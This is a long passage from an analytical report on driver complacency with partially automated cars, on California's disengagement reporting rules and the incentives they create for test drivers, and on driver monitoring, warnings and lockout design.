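The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a charity linked to the American motoring association, has funded two larger studies. Its *Understanding the Impact of Technology* (2019) combines recordings of 30 owners, who each drove their own car for about a year, with recordings of 120 people who borrowed a car for four weeks. With adaptive cruise control and lane keeping both on, the owners had 50% higher odds of doing any secondary task and 80% higher odds of doing one that used their eyes or hands. The borrowers, however, did more secondary tasks when driving by hand.

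The research team suggests that the borrowers were still in a "novelty phase", testing the systems and not yet trusting them. They had also received detailed training, which the owners had not. But the borrowers weren't more alert in every way. They showed signs of drowsiness in 5.4% of the sampled periods with both systems on, compared with 3.4% with both off. The owners showed such signs on only 0.6% of trips.

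Drivers in that study chose when to use the automation, so they may have switched it on mainly when the road was easy and looking away seemed safe. In *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with no experience of such systems one of five Level 2 car models each for six to eight weeks of commuting. They dealt with the problem better by having participants drive without the automation on one randomly chosen day each week, so they could compare the same driver on the same roads with and without it.

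The participants used the automation more than 70% of the time. As the weeks passed, they triggered more warnings and did more secondary tasks, but secondary tasks increased whether or not the automation was on. Strayer and colleagues therefore think participants may have become comfortable multitasking in that particular car. This finding is the best evidence that automation didn't cause all of the change in other trials, although it doesn't explain why the first two Volvo groups changed much more with Pilot Assist than without it.

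### Evidence that drivers stayed ready

Strayer and colleagues also measured drivers' mental workload by having them respond to simple signals as they drove. Slower responses suggest that driving is taking more of their attention. Workload was higher with the automation on than off. The researchers took this as a sign that drivers were watching the road and the car more closely, though an unfamiliar system could also be tiring to supervise. After six to eight weeks of practice, workload with the automation on fell on the easier stretch of motorway but not in the same way on the harder one. Drivers also used the automation less in demanding conditions, which looks more like sensible adjustment than neglect.

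Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT reported a still more favourable result in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019). They examined 18,928 Autopilot disengagements and found 8,729 "tricky situations", in which the driver faced a challenge that could have become dangerous. Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged the driver "functionally vigilant" in every one. The term means that the driver both notices critical signals and chooses sensibly when to supervise and when to drive by hand.

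According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, the drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6% of the situations and responded promptly in another 4.5%. The rest were classed as "other", and none involved a slow or missed response. The cars covered 323,384 miles, 34.8% of them on Autopilot.

The study's weakness is that the researchers looked for tricky situations only around disengagements. If a driver was looking at a phone while the car drifted towards a lorry and then corrected itself, Autopilot stayed on and the lapse never entered the sample. The study therefore shows that drivers were nearly always ready when Autopilot switched off in a difficult situation, but not how often they were unready at other times.

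This also means the finding doesn't contradict the glance studies. A driver who looks at the centre screen for three seconds at a time on an empty road, but puts the phone down before a junction, would count as functionally vigilant and still have long glances off the road. The risk comes from problems that arise without warning, like the obstacle on the Swedish test track.

### Newness, self-selection or weaker automation

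Some drivers begin cautiously and relax later, as they would if newness kept them attentive. Groups A and B of the Volvo trial did this, and the AAA Foundation's borrowers were more careful than its owners. But group C was distracted in its first two weeks, and some people relax within an hour. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed 12 drivers on a single 40-minute trip in a Tesla Model S in England. Eleven of them drove hands-free for at least a minute at some point. One did so for 77 seconds, through a visual warning and a tone, until the safety driver in the passenger seat intervened.

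All 12 drivers had used driver assistance before, and only two of them did anything unrelated to driving. They may have been watching the road carefully even when they weren't holding the wheel. It is more worrying that four of them at some point thought Autopilot was on when it was off, because then nobody is steering. That error comes from unfamiliarity as much as from trust, so new users have their own problems even if they pay attention.

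Self-selection could bias the results in either direction. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users*, by the journalist Edward Niedermeyer, points out that the MIT project recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where many people admire the company and own its shares. Owners who knew they were on camera might have driven carefully to make Autopilot look good. MIT also screened the drivers it lent cars to and trained them more than a dealer would. Niedermeyer is an open critic of Tesla and says that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter, but the objection about recruitment doesn't depend on his views. It also applies in part to the studies that found complacency, whose drivers volunteered and knew about the cameras but still looked away.

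Weaker automation seems the most plausible reason for the difference, together with the way MIT chose its situations. Drivers met a tricky situation about once every 13 Autopilot miles. Fridman and colleagues suggested that Autopilot's imperfections, and drivers' experiments with its limits, may have kept people alert. If so, their result describes drivers who noticed the car's faults every quarter of an hour or so, and is weak evidence about drivers of a 2026 car that can go for weeks without an obvious mistake.

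No published field trial has yet varied only how often the car fails while keeping the driver and the road the same. The laboratory experiments on constant and varying reliability are the closest substitute. Most of the trials above lasted about a month, and the longest followed people for about a year, so they provide little evidence about drivers in their third year with the same system.

### Google's commuters

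Google faced this problem earlier than most carmakers. In autumn 2012 it lent automated Lexus cars to employees outside the project, who could switch on the automation for the motorway part of their commute. Google reported in its monthly project report for October 2015 that the volunteers had promised in writing to pay attention all the time and knew that a camera was recording them. They enjoyed the system and arrived less tired. One of them, travelling at 65 mph, turned round to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone.

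In 2017 John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, showed reporters film of employees at the wheel putting on make-up, using their phones and, in one case, sleeping. He said such drivers found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company stopped developing a product that relied on a driver to take over and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

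Some of the Google employees stopped watching within weeks, even though they knew about the camera and had good reason to behave. This suggests that drivers don't need months to become complacent, and that knowing about a camera may not be enough to stop them. Google never published how many employees took part or how often they looked away, so the rate is unknown. Tesla and other carmakers saw the same risk and chose to sell supervised systems with reminders to pay attention.

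### Sleeping drivers

Videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas have circulated for years. In September 2019, a motorist on a Massachusetts motorway filmed a Tesla in which the driver and passenger both had their heads down. Tesla responded that many such videos looked like pranks or hoaxes. In a better-documented case from July 2020, police in Alberta said they had found a Tesla travelling at more than 140 km/h with both front seats fully reclined and both occupants apparently asleep. They charged the driver.

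In interviews, Autopilot and FSD users also admitted to driving with their hands and minds off the task, and some had slept. Reagan and colleagues single out those who defeated the sensors to avoid prompts to steer. Mueller and colleagues cite an IIHS survey in which many regular users of partial automation said they believed it makes side activities safer. Drivers who believe this may feel that they are acting responsibly when they text at the wheel.

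None of this shows how often drivers fall asleep. Suppose Tesla's 1.74 million FSD subscribers each make one trip a day with the system, or about 635 million trips a year. If drivers fall asleep on one trip in 10 million, that is about 64 cases a year, compared with more than 6,000 if they do so on one trip in 100,000. A few dozen videos would be compatible with either figure, because nobody films most sleeping drivers.

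A rate would also need to be compared with manual driving, in which people fall asleep too. Someone who nods off in an ordinary car usually leaves the lane within seconds and is recorded as a crash. In a partially automated car, the same person may travel for miles and be filmed instead. The automation could make sleeping drivers much more visible while preventing some of their crashes. It could also encourage people to drive when they are too tired, and the videos can't show which effect is larger.

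Even after an investigation, the driver's state may remain unclear. In the Katy crash, the driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but could have done so while unconscious, impatient or complacent.

### What crash data can and cannot show

Ian Reagan of IIHS said in 2020 that investigators had named driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash whose investigation he had seen. Inattention can therefore be deadly, but working out how much it raises the risk would also require knowing how often drivers are inattentive without crashing.

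Suppose drivers are inattentive in 90% of crashes. If they are inattentive for 30% of their driving time, their crash rate while inattentive is (0.9 / 0.3) / (0.1 / 0.7), or 21 times the rate while attentive. If they are inattentive for 60% of the time, it is only 6 times as high. Researchers can get the share of crashes from crash reports, but they need cameras in ordinary cars to measure the share of driving time.

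The same problem applies to Elon Musk's remark, quoted by The Drive, that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users who have become complacent. He may be right, but experienced users also drive most of the miles, so they would have most of the accidents even if experience made no difference.

A lack of crashes can also be misleading. MIT's cars had none in about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, but the true rate could still be as high as one in 37,500 miles (3 / 112,500), at 95% confidence. American drivers typically go several times that far between crashes reported to the police, so a system that crashed several times as often as they do could also have had no crashes over the distance MIT recorded.

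The AAA Foundation's 2019 study counted near misses, which are more frequent than crashes. The owners had 45 safety-critical events with the systems on and 92 with them available but off, but the rates did not differ significantly after adjustment for how much people drove in each mode. The borrowers had a significantly higher rate with the systems on, perhaps because they were exploring what the car could do. Secondary tasks did not significantly affect the rate in either group.

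With the automation on, the owners were more distracted without a measurable increase in near misses, while the borrowers were less distracted and had more near misses. With so few events, a real effect of distraction could easily have gone unnoticed. The automation may also compensate for some inattention by keeping the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Reagan and colleagues leave open whether partial automation makes driving safer overall. IIHS reported in 2020 that insurance claims showed no benefit from adding lane centring to adaptive cruise control.

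American crash reports can't settle the question either. They record that a system was on shortly before impact, but not how many miles drivers travel with it, on which roads, or where they were looking. Motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so a carmaker that compares automated motorway miles with all manually driven miles will find fewer crashes per mile under automation even if the system doesn't improve safety.

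### Signs of complacency, from mild to serious

A driver or fleet manager can look for these signs of complacency without waiting for a crash. They are ordered by how much each one reduces the driver's ability to intervene.

| Sign | Evidence from drivers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the mirrors less | Fewer driving-related glances with Autopilot on | Knowledge of where it is safe to steer |
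| Rests hands and feet far from the controls | More hands-free driving as soon as Autopilot is on | Part of a second in responding |
| Looks away for more than two seconds at a time | 22% of glances down or at the centre screen | Much of the time budget in a sudden conflict |
| Fits side tasks between reminders | More silent reminders and fewer escalated ones over a month | Attention for most of the interval |
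| Doesn't know whether the automation is on | 4 of 12 drivers on a first trip | Possibly all steering |
| Lets warnings escalate, or reactivates after a lockout | 4 of 14 drivers locked out, 3 of whom tried to reactivate | Any response for half a minute or so |
| Defeats the monitoring system | Admissions in interviews | The last check on the driver |
| Sleeps | Police reports, videos and interviews | The supervisor |

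The milder signs mean little on their own. Someone who takes a hand off the wheel on an empty motorway may be watching carefully, and an attentive driver can get many reminders in an unfamiliar car. A trend over several weeks is more informative, especially if the person's manual driving on the same roads does not change in the same way. To measure the trend, a fleet manager should count events per hour or mile with the automation on, since a driver who uses it more will trigger more of them.

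The longest glances deserve more attention than the average. A driver who looks away sixty times for one second and another who looks away twice for thirty seconds have both spent a minute with their eyes off the road, but only the second was certain to miss a hazard that developed in five seconds. A single case of anything in the last three rows of the table warrants action, because a driver who, for example, tapes a weight to the wheel has already decided not to supervise.

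Cameras will miss drivers who watch the road but leave hazards to the car, as drivers did on the Swedish track. Drivers can sometimes notice this in themselves. If the car has just slowed for a queue and the driver can't say when they would have braked, they were watching the traffic but not supervising the automation.

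## How counting disengagements changes when drivers intervene

For years, the best-known public measure of self-driving cars was the number of miles a prototype had driven divided by the number of times its driver took over. This score depends on the driver as well as the car. A driver can improve it by waiting longer before intervening, so rewarding a good score gives drivers a reason to wait.

### What California required

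From 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) made companies report disengagements of the automated vehicles they were testing on public roads. Under *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, companies had to report a switch to manual control only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to "take immediate manual control". For each disengagement, their annual reports had to give the type of road, the cause in plain language, and who had started it. The reports also had to give each car's monthly mileage in autonomous mode.

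The wording about safe operation left companies a lot of discretion over what to report. They did not have to report a driver switching the automation off at the end of a shift. But when a driver braked because the car seemed to be approaching a cyclist too fast, the company had to judge whether the driver had prevented a collision or the car had been about to slow down anyway.

Companies could also leave out a good deal of driving. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) lists private roads, other states, simulation, and any system below Level 3 as exclusions, so a company testing a Level 2 system did not have to report disengagements. The rule also exempted driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs before it can charge passengers.

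The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) reports that companies drove more than 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them with no driver. It gives Waymo's total as 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, so much of the automated driving in the state probably never came under the disengagement reporting rule.

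The reports also contained little detail. Khan, LeMaster and Najm analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023 in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (2024), a study for a research centre at the US Department of Transportation. Humans started 86% of the disengagements on average, in some cases only out of caution. Only 4% of the reports had a distinct description of what happened, so a reader usually can't tell a cautious takeover from one that prevented a crash.

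Statewide totals were no more informative. Khan and colleagues summarise an earlier study that counted 159,840 disengagements in 3.67 million miles between 2014 and 2018, or one every 23 miles. That average mostly reflected how two companies kept their records, because they reported about 147,000 of the disengagements and labelled every disengagement that a human began "operator takeover".

### Two drivers with the same car

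A driver can change the score, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a car's software produces 100 doubtful moments in 10,000 miles. Two of them would end in a crash if nobody intervened, and intervening always prevents the crash. The table compares three drivers.

| Driver | Interventions | Crashes prevented, out of 2 | Miles per disengagement | Miles per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
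| Takes over at every doubt | 100 | 2 | 100 | No crashes |
| Takes over in the 10 moments that look worst | 10 | 1.8 on average | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Takes over in 10 moments at random | 10 | 0.2 on average | 1,000 | About 5,600 |

With the same software, the second driver scores ten times as well as the first, but crashes once every 50,000 miles. This driver is unusually good at recognising danger, and prevents 90% of the crashes while interrupting only about 8% of the safe moments. The third driver lacks this skill and crashes nine times as often as the second, but gets the same score.

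Crash records might not reveal the problem for a long time. California now requires 50,000 miles of testing with a driver before a company can test a light vehicle without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The second driver has about a 37% chance of covering that distance without a crash. If that happens, the company could easily credit its clean crash record and excellent score to its software.

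### What a penalty does to the threshold

As assumed earlier, an unneeded intervention does 1 unit of harm and an accident does 10,000. Over 10,000 miles, the first driver makes 98 unneeded interventions, which do 98 units of harm. The second averages 8.2 unneeded interventions but allows an average of 0.2 accidents, for a total of about 2,008 units. The driver with the better score therefore does about twenty times as much harm.

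Suppose the employer cares about the score, and each unneeded intervention brings the driver a penalty of 100 units instead of 1, for instance through a lost bonus or an awkward talk with a manager. If intervening always works, the intervention threshold rises from 1/10,001 (about 1 in 10,000) to 100/10,100 (about 1 in 100). A driver who follows the new threshold will let the car continue at a 1 in 200 risk of a crash.

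This is enough to make the first driver adopt the second driver's policy. The 90 moments that the second driver lets pass contain 0.2 crashes, an average risk of 1 in 450 per moment. A driver should take over at that level of risk under the original threshold but not under the new one. The change comes well before the penalty reaches 100 units, because the second policy leaves the driver better off once they lose more than about 22 units for each unneeded intervention.

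Even a conscientious driver who weighs up their own costs correctly can therefore put other people in more danger.

### Simulating what would have happened

Waymo avoided part of this problem. According to Harris (2017), in *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, the company admitted that its drivers took the wheel many thousands of times a year. Waymo later simulated what the car would have done without them, and reported only the cases in which the car would have done something unsafe. The company drove 635,868 miles in California in 2016, and the number of miles between problems depends heavily on which problems it counts.

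| What Waymo counted in 2016 | Number | Miles per event |
|---|---|---|
| Reported disengagements | 124 | 5,100 |
| Reported disengagements caused by software | 51 | 12,500 |
| Disengagements that would have ended in a collision | 9 | 70,700 |

The simulation removes most of the pressure to wait. Suppose the driver pays a penalty *K* only when the simulation shows that the intervention was needed. Intervening then costs (1 − *p*)*E* + *pK*, and doing nothing costs *pM*, so the threshold becomes

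*E* / (*E* + *M* − *K*).

With *E* = 1, *M* = 10,000 and a penalty of 99 units, the threshold for taking over is 1 in 9,902, almost the same as with no penalty. The driver can take over whenever in doubt, because the company won't count the intervention if it turns out to be unnecessary.

The drawback is that the company whose reputation depends on the result also runs the simulation. Koopman imagines a company that reports a disengagement only if the simulated car hits something. That company could reasonably leave out a disengagement if the car would have missed a pedestrian by several metres, but it could also leave one out if the car would have missed by an inch. Waymo's 2016 test was broader, since it reported any unsafe behaviour, but outsiders had no way to check what Waymo considered unsafe.

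Simulation also can't reveal a missed intervention, because it starts from a disengagement. If a car runs a red light on an empty street and the driver doesn't intervene, the company has no takeover to simulate.

### The case against the count

Few people defend using disengagement counts to rank companies. In 2016 Bosch reported more than 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles, a rate thousands of times as high as Waymo's. Harris points out that each company counted in its own way, so the difference did not mean Waymo's cars were thousands of times safer. The California DMV describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

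Companies also used their test permits for different purposes. Bryant Walker Smith, a professor at the University of South Carolina, told Harris that some carmakers reported so few miles and so many disengagements that their engineers seemed to be taking a car out occasionally to collect data for a specific project. Tesla's figures are a poor measure of how well its cars drove. It reported no disengagements for 2015 and 182 in 550 miles for 2016, nearly all of them in four cars over one long weekend, possibly during the filming of a promotional video.

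Smith also wanted to know what happened when the automation disengaged by itself. The disengagement was much less serious if the automation could have pulled over safely than if it handed control of a moving car to the driver, but both count the same.

Koopman mainly objects to the incentive that counting disengagements creates. A company gets a worse score if it tells its drivers to be extra careful or starts testing in rain. It gets a better score if it drives round an empty block at four in the morning, though it learns very little. He expects competition to make people decide that borderline cases are probably safe enough, especially when the next round of funding may depend on the score, but he doesn't accuse companies of manipulating it deliberately.

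Brad Templeton (2019), in *California Is Collecting the 2019 Robocar Disengagement Reports. It Should Stop*, argues that the state was measuring the wrong thing, because the public needs to know whether testing is safe, not how good the prototypes are. He suggests making crashes by automated cars cost two or three times as much as they would if a negligent human had caused them. In the threshold formula, tripling *M* lowers the threshold from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30,000, so a company that follows the formula would want its drivers to intervene sooner. But if the company still penalises the driver 100 units for an unneeded intervention, the threshold falls only to about 1 in 300, so the company would also have to stop penalising interventions.

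The companies disliked the reports too. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from a law firm, quotes one chief executive who called them "woefully inadequate" for judging whether a vehicle is ready for commercial use. A carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), doubted that disengagements were a valid measure of safety and objected to the burden of reporting them. The arithmetic of the two drivers supports the doubts about validity, though companies have an obvious interest in publishing less about their failures.

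### The case for reporting

For most of the period, the public had little information besides the disengagement reports, because crashes were rare and companies kept their test data secret. *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, used the reports to argue that the cars still needed a human who could take control. That conclusion doesn't require counts precise enough to rank companies. If a company's own drivers have to take over every few miles because the technology fails, the car isn't ready to drive alone.

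In its June 2025 comments on the state's draft rules, San Francisco's transport authority still asked for disengagement rates, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and immobilised vehicles (SFCTA, 2025). Publishing these figures together would make a misleading disengagement rate easier to spot, for example if a company's disengagements fell while its collisions rose.

Trends within one company can also be informative, because its method of counting may stay the same. Waymo's simulated collisions fell from 13 in 2015 to 9 in 2016, although its cars drove 50% more miles. If the underlying rate had not changed, a result at least this good would occur by chance about one time in 18, so a real improvement is likely but not certain. Simulated collisions are also better evidence than takeovers, because extra caution by drivers wouldn't increase them.

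Cruise, another developer, reduced its rate from over 500 disengagements per 1,000 miles in June 2015 to under 3 in September 2016. The first rate is based on only a handful of disengagements in less than five miles of driving, but a fall this large is hard to attribute to chance. The fall could reflect easier roads or more patient drivers as well as better software. Separating these explanations would require knowing whether Cruise had changed its routes or its instructions to drivers, which companies did not have to report.

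Annual reports were also too slow to give much warning. Harris notes that Arizona and Pennsylvania, where Uber was testing in early 2017, required no reports. Under California's rule, a company's first report covered the period up to 30 November of the year after it received its permit. If Arizona had had the same rule, a company that started testing there in early 2017 would have first reported at about the beginning of 2019, after the Tempe crash of March 2018.

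### What replaced the report

California has abolished the disengagement report, after first considering expanding it. A superseded passage in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a draft of the new rules, would have required monthly reports and counted every takeover that the test driver thought appropriate, "irrespective of the results of simulations". The only exceptions were disengagements that the company expected, either as part of a planned test or at the edge of the area where the car could operate. This would have stopped companies from using simulation to exclude harmless takeovers, but it would also have counted cautious takeovers against them.

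After industry objections, the state reversed its position. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons that don't indicate a failure. It also describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including precautionary ones, which is broader than the rule's actual wording. Since the regulator's description didn't match its own rule, it isn't surprising that companies also differed on what counted as a disengagement.

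California adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026. Most monthly reporting began on 26 August, and the first quarterly reports, for vehicles already in service, were due by 30 September, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Crash reports, which companies must file in the federal format, were due from the start.

| New report | What companies must count |
|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers by a test driver in response to a malfunction that keeps the automation from driving reliably |
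| Immobilisations | Stops in a traffic lane by a driverless car that a person then has to drive or retrieve |
| Braking events | Braking by the automation during testing, harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slowing the car by at least 3 m/s, on roads with limits of 35 mph or more |
| Miles travelled | Distance driven in autonomous mode |

The first line matters most for test drivers, because taking over out of caution, with no malfunction, no longer adds to any count. This should remove most of the penalty in the two-driver example, unless companies keep their own internal scores.

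But the new definition is also ambiguous. If every sensor and computer is working but the software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will stay on the pavement, the automation has made a dangerous mistake, yet a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. In the reports that Khan and colleagues studied, prediction was the most common known type of cause, at about 24%, so how companies read the definition could affect the reporting of many disengagements. The California DMV draft of January 2026 does require companies to report system failures whatever a simulation predicts.

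The report on braking could even encourage drivers to intervene earlier. It covers only braking by the automation, so the company apparently has nothing to report if a test driver brakes first. A driver under pressure to keep the number of reported braking events low would take over before the car brakes hard, and intervening too early is usually safer than intervening too late.

None of the new reports cover Level 2 systems. Manufacturers of privately owned Level 3 cars must report the system failures they learn about in which the user took over. California's statistics don't include owners supervising FSD unless there is a crash.

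### Whether drivers really waited longer

Koopman and Templeton predict how people will respond to an incentive. Neither offers measurements of when drivers intervened before and after California began counting disengagements, so their arguments don't prove that the state's report made any test driver wait longer to intervene.

The known cases of companies telling drivers to wait don't prove that public reporting makes drivers intervene later, either. The Chinese companies that wanted drivers to be less sensitive and the supervisors of Tesla's Project Rodeo wanted better data about the car. California's reporting rule did not apply to tests in China or to Level 2 systems. These cases do show that employers can persuade drivers to hold back, and a published score would give employers another reason to ask.

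In the earlier study that Khan and colleagues summarise, humans began 75% of disengagements, after the researchers had removed the two largest reporters and some other cases. By 2022 and 2023, the figure was 86%. This rise might seem to be evidence against the idea that companies were discouraging cautious takeovers, since that should have reduced the share that humans began.

But this share is a poor guide to whether pressure from managers makes humans take over less often. If such pressure had halved human takeovers in 2022 and 2023 while the automation's own disengagements stayed the same, humans would still have begun 75% of disengagements, instead of 86%. The companies in the two periods also differed, and better automation may disengage itself less often, which would raise the human share.

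California stopped counting disengagements in 2026, which makes a better test possible. Companies could compare how often their test drivers took over before and after the change, and how much time was left when they did. Drivers for the same company in another state would serve as a control group, because they get the same software updates but aren't subject to the California rule. If the count had discouraged drivers from intervening, those in California should now take over earlier and more often than before, relative to the control group. Companies already have the vehicle logs they need, but they have little reason to publish results that might embarrass them.

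### Owners who keep score

Owners don't report their interventions to a regulator, but some Tesla owners log their drives on the FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer website that calculates the miles between critical disengagements. Owners decide for themselves whether an intervention was critical. They therefore have less incentive to wait than test drivers did, because they can take over early and record the intervention as minor. The figure is also less reliable, because an owner who admires the car may record a close call as minor, and people who log their drives are hardly typical.

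Drivers have a stronger incentive not to intervene when they are trying to complete a whole trip without interventions, because a single one ruins the record. In December 2025 a Tesla owner reported crossing the United States, from Los Angeles to South Carolina, without intervening. A driver who takes over early in such a trip can start again with little lost, but one who takes over near the end loses days of effort. If the record is worth as much to them as avoiding 500 needless interventions, their threshold for intervening rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20. A successful trip is therefore weak evidence that the car never needed help, because a driver who badly wants a perfect record will let the car continue in situations where other owners would have taken over.

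People also hear about the successes more than the failures. Suppose a car needs help at random, once every 1,000 miles on average. If a hundred owners each try a 2,700-mile trip, about six or seven will finish without the car needing help, and those are the owners who post videos.

A screen that shows owners what share of their miles the car drove measures how much they use the automation, not how often they intervene. The share falls whenever they drive by hand. Taking over for a few seconds hardly changes it, but avoiding the automation in heavy rain or through roadworks lowers it much more, even though driving by hand may be wise in those conditions.

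Insurance can also give drivers a financial reason not to intervene. In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade announced that it would charge Tesla owners about half its usual rate per mile when FSD was driving. Suppose the usual rate is 10 cents a mile and the discounted rate is 5 cents. A driver who takes over for a mile then pays 5 cents more. If the driver already counts the annoyance of a needless intervention as a 10-cent loss, the threshold for intervening rises only from 1 in 10,000 to 1.5 in 10,000, so the discount should have little effect on any single decision to intervene.

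The lower insurance price for automated miles may have more influence on whether the driver switches the automation on at all. Someone who commutes 20 miles a day and prefers to drive by hand gives up a dollar a day, or about $250 over a working year. That could persuade some people to use the system on roads where they don't trust it, or when they are too tired to supervise it. But the insurer also pays for the crashes, so it has good reason to raise the price if automated miles turn out to be more dangerous than it expected, whereas a company with a good disengagement score had no such reason to question the score.

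The effect on owners' interventions is also a hypothesis. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of when the same people intervene with and without a record to protect or a discount to lose. An insurer that receives mileage data from the car could make part of that comparison by checking whether new customers start using the automation on harder roads once the discount begins.

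## Keeping supervision effective and checking that it works

Manufacturers can monitor drivers and limit where the automation runs. Employers of test drivers can also train them, shorten their shifts or put a second person in the car.

### Monitoring hands and eyes

Older systems for monitoring drivers, like the one in the 2020 Model 3, check for force on the steering wheel, which is a poor measure of whether the driver is looking at the road. Requiring hands on the wheel also made no noticeable difference to crashes on the Swedish test track.

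Newer cars use a camera to estimate where the driver is looking. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), none of the 14 partial automation systems rated met all the monitoring requirements. Ford's two systems came closest, and their main failure was not detecting when the driver's hands were busy with something else. Yet one of them, the hands-free BlueCruise, was on during two fatal crashes eight days apart in early 2024.

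NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes. In San Antonio, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary car at about 75 mph while its driver was distracted by the infotainment system. In Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a stationary car at 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit and pushed it into a second stationary car. The Mach-E's driver was impaired and probably using a phone. The drivers of all three stationary cars died. In both crashes, a car ahead of the Mach-E had swerved around the stationary car moments earlier, and neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked.

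Ford's system timed how long a driver looked away, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer. If such a timer ran out after five seconds, a driver who repeatedly looked down for 4.5 seconds and up for half a second would spend 90% of the time looking away and never get a warning. A system that added up the time spent looking away, and warned when it reached ten seconds within any twenty, would warn this driver after 11 seconds. The camera also could not distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at an object in front of it. NTSB (2026) has asked Ford and NHTSA for monitoring that corrects both faults.

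Some drivers defeat monitoring of either kind. Koopman accepts that manufacturers can't prevent every form of misuse, but expects them to guard against the foreseeable ones. He counts buying an advanced Level 2 car to get home after drinking among these, and wants the monitoring to detect impairment and switch the automation off. He also wants monitoring to become "attention management", in which the car helps drivers stay attentive and withholds the automation if they don't.

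Tesla may be loosening its monitoring of drivers. In December 2025, Elon Musk was asked whether drivers could text while using version 14.2.1 of Full Self-Driving, and he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes" (Fortune, 2025). This implies that drivers can use their phones to some extent in light traffic without a warning, but Musk gave no time limits. Reuters (2026) found in May 2026 that Tesla had still not officially allowed texting and still stated on its website that drivers must actively supervise the car. If the camera system now gives fewer warnings for the same behavior, a fall in warnings would no longer show that drivers are paying more attention.

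Tesla has also shown some drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", according to *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026), from Representative Krishnamoorthi's office. Krishnamoorthi objects that the message encourages people to use the system just when they may be less able to supervise it. The automation might keep a drowsy driver from drifting out of the lane, but the driver would still have to notice the car's errors. Advice to stop and rest would not rely on that.

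### Warnings, slowing and lockout

A monitoring system needs to respond when it detects inattention, and IIHS sets time limits for each step of that response. *Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues at BMW, describes a test car that responds much sooner than those limits require.

| Step after the driver looks away | IIHS limit | Distance travelled by then at 65 mph | BMW test car |
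|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in two forms, such as sound and light | 10 seconds | 290 metres | 3–5 seconds |
| Stronger warning | 20 seconds | 580 metres | 7–9 seconds |
| Car begins to slow down | 35 seconds | 1,020 metres | 11–13 seconds |

In the motorway scene, the driver could look away for only about 2.8 seconds and still brake in time, so even the BMW's first warning might come too late. Such warnings shorten long lapses but do little about a three-second glance at the wrong moment. Many cars warned later than the BMW, and seven of the 14 systems gave no two-part warning within 15 seconds.

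The form of the warning matters too. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) compared sounds alone with two other interfaces in a driving simulator. One added information behind the steering wheel, and the other used lights to direct attention outside the car and a vibrating seat to prompt action. The lights helped drivers detect hazards, but neither interface helped them intervene better than sounds alone. The researchers suspect that the combined signals annoyed drivers when they had to act.

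If the driver ignores the warnings, IIHS wants the car to slow down, call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. Only General Motors' Super Cruise did all of this, and three other systems took no emergency action. Slowing down is better than continuing at 65 mph with an unconscious driver, but a car that stops in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. Koopman therefore asks that the car stop in a way that is safe for its surroundings, which on a motorway would usually mean on the shoulder.

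A lockout gives drivers a reason to respond to warnings. It also returns the whole driving task to someone who has just failed to pay attention. Taking over the driving may be enough to make a bored driver alert again, but a sleepy driver needs to stop driving.

### Sharing the steering

Some cars keep lane centring on while the driver steers, so both apply force to the wheel. The driver can move over slightly for a lorry without switching it off. IIHS rewards this because physical involvement may help people stay mentally involved. Eleven of the 14 systems IIHS rated earned a good score for it. Super Cruise and both Tesla systems scored poorly because lane centring switched off when the driver steered.

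Studies reviewed by van den Beukel and colleagues found that steering wheels and pedals with force feedback kept drivers involved and improved their performance with less effort. But when the automation is wrong, the driver has to overpower it, as participants in a study by George and colleagues did when their simulated car steered towards a motorcyclist. Shared steering is therefore safest when the driver can override the system with little force.

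### Limits on speed, roads and weather

A driver may know that a system doesn't work in fog but not know when haze counts as fog, or how worn a lane marking must be before the camera can't detect it. Koopman argues that the car should enforce such limits itself, by refusing to switch the system on or by handing control back to the driver in an orderly way. Drivers who use the system successfully outside its limits also learn to see those limits as too cautious.

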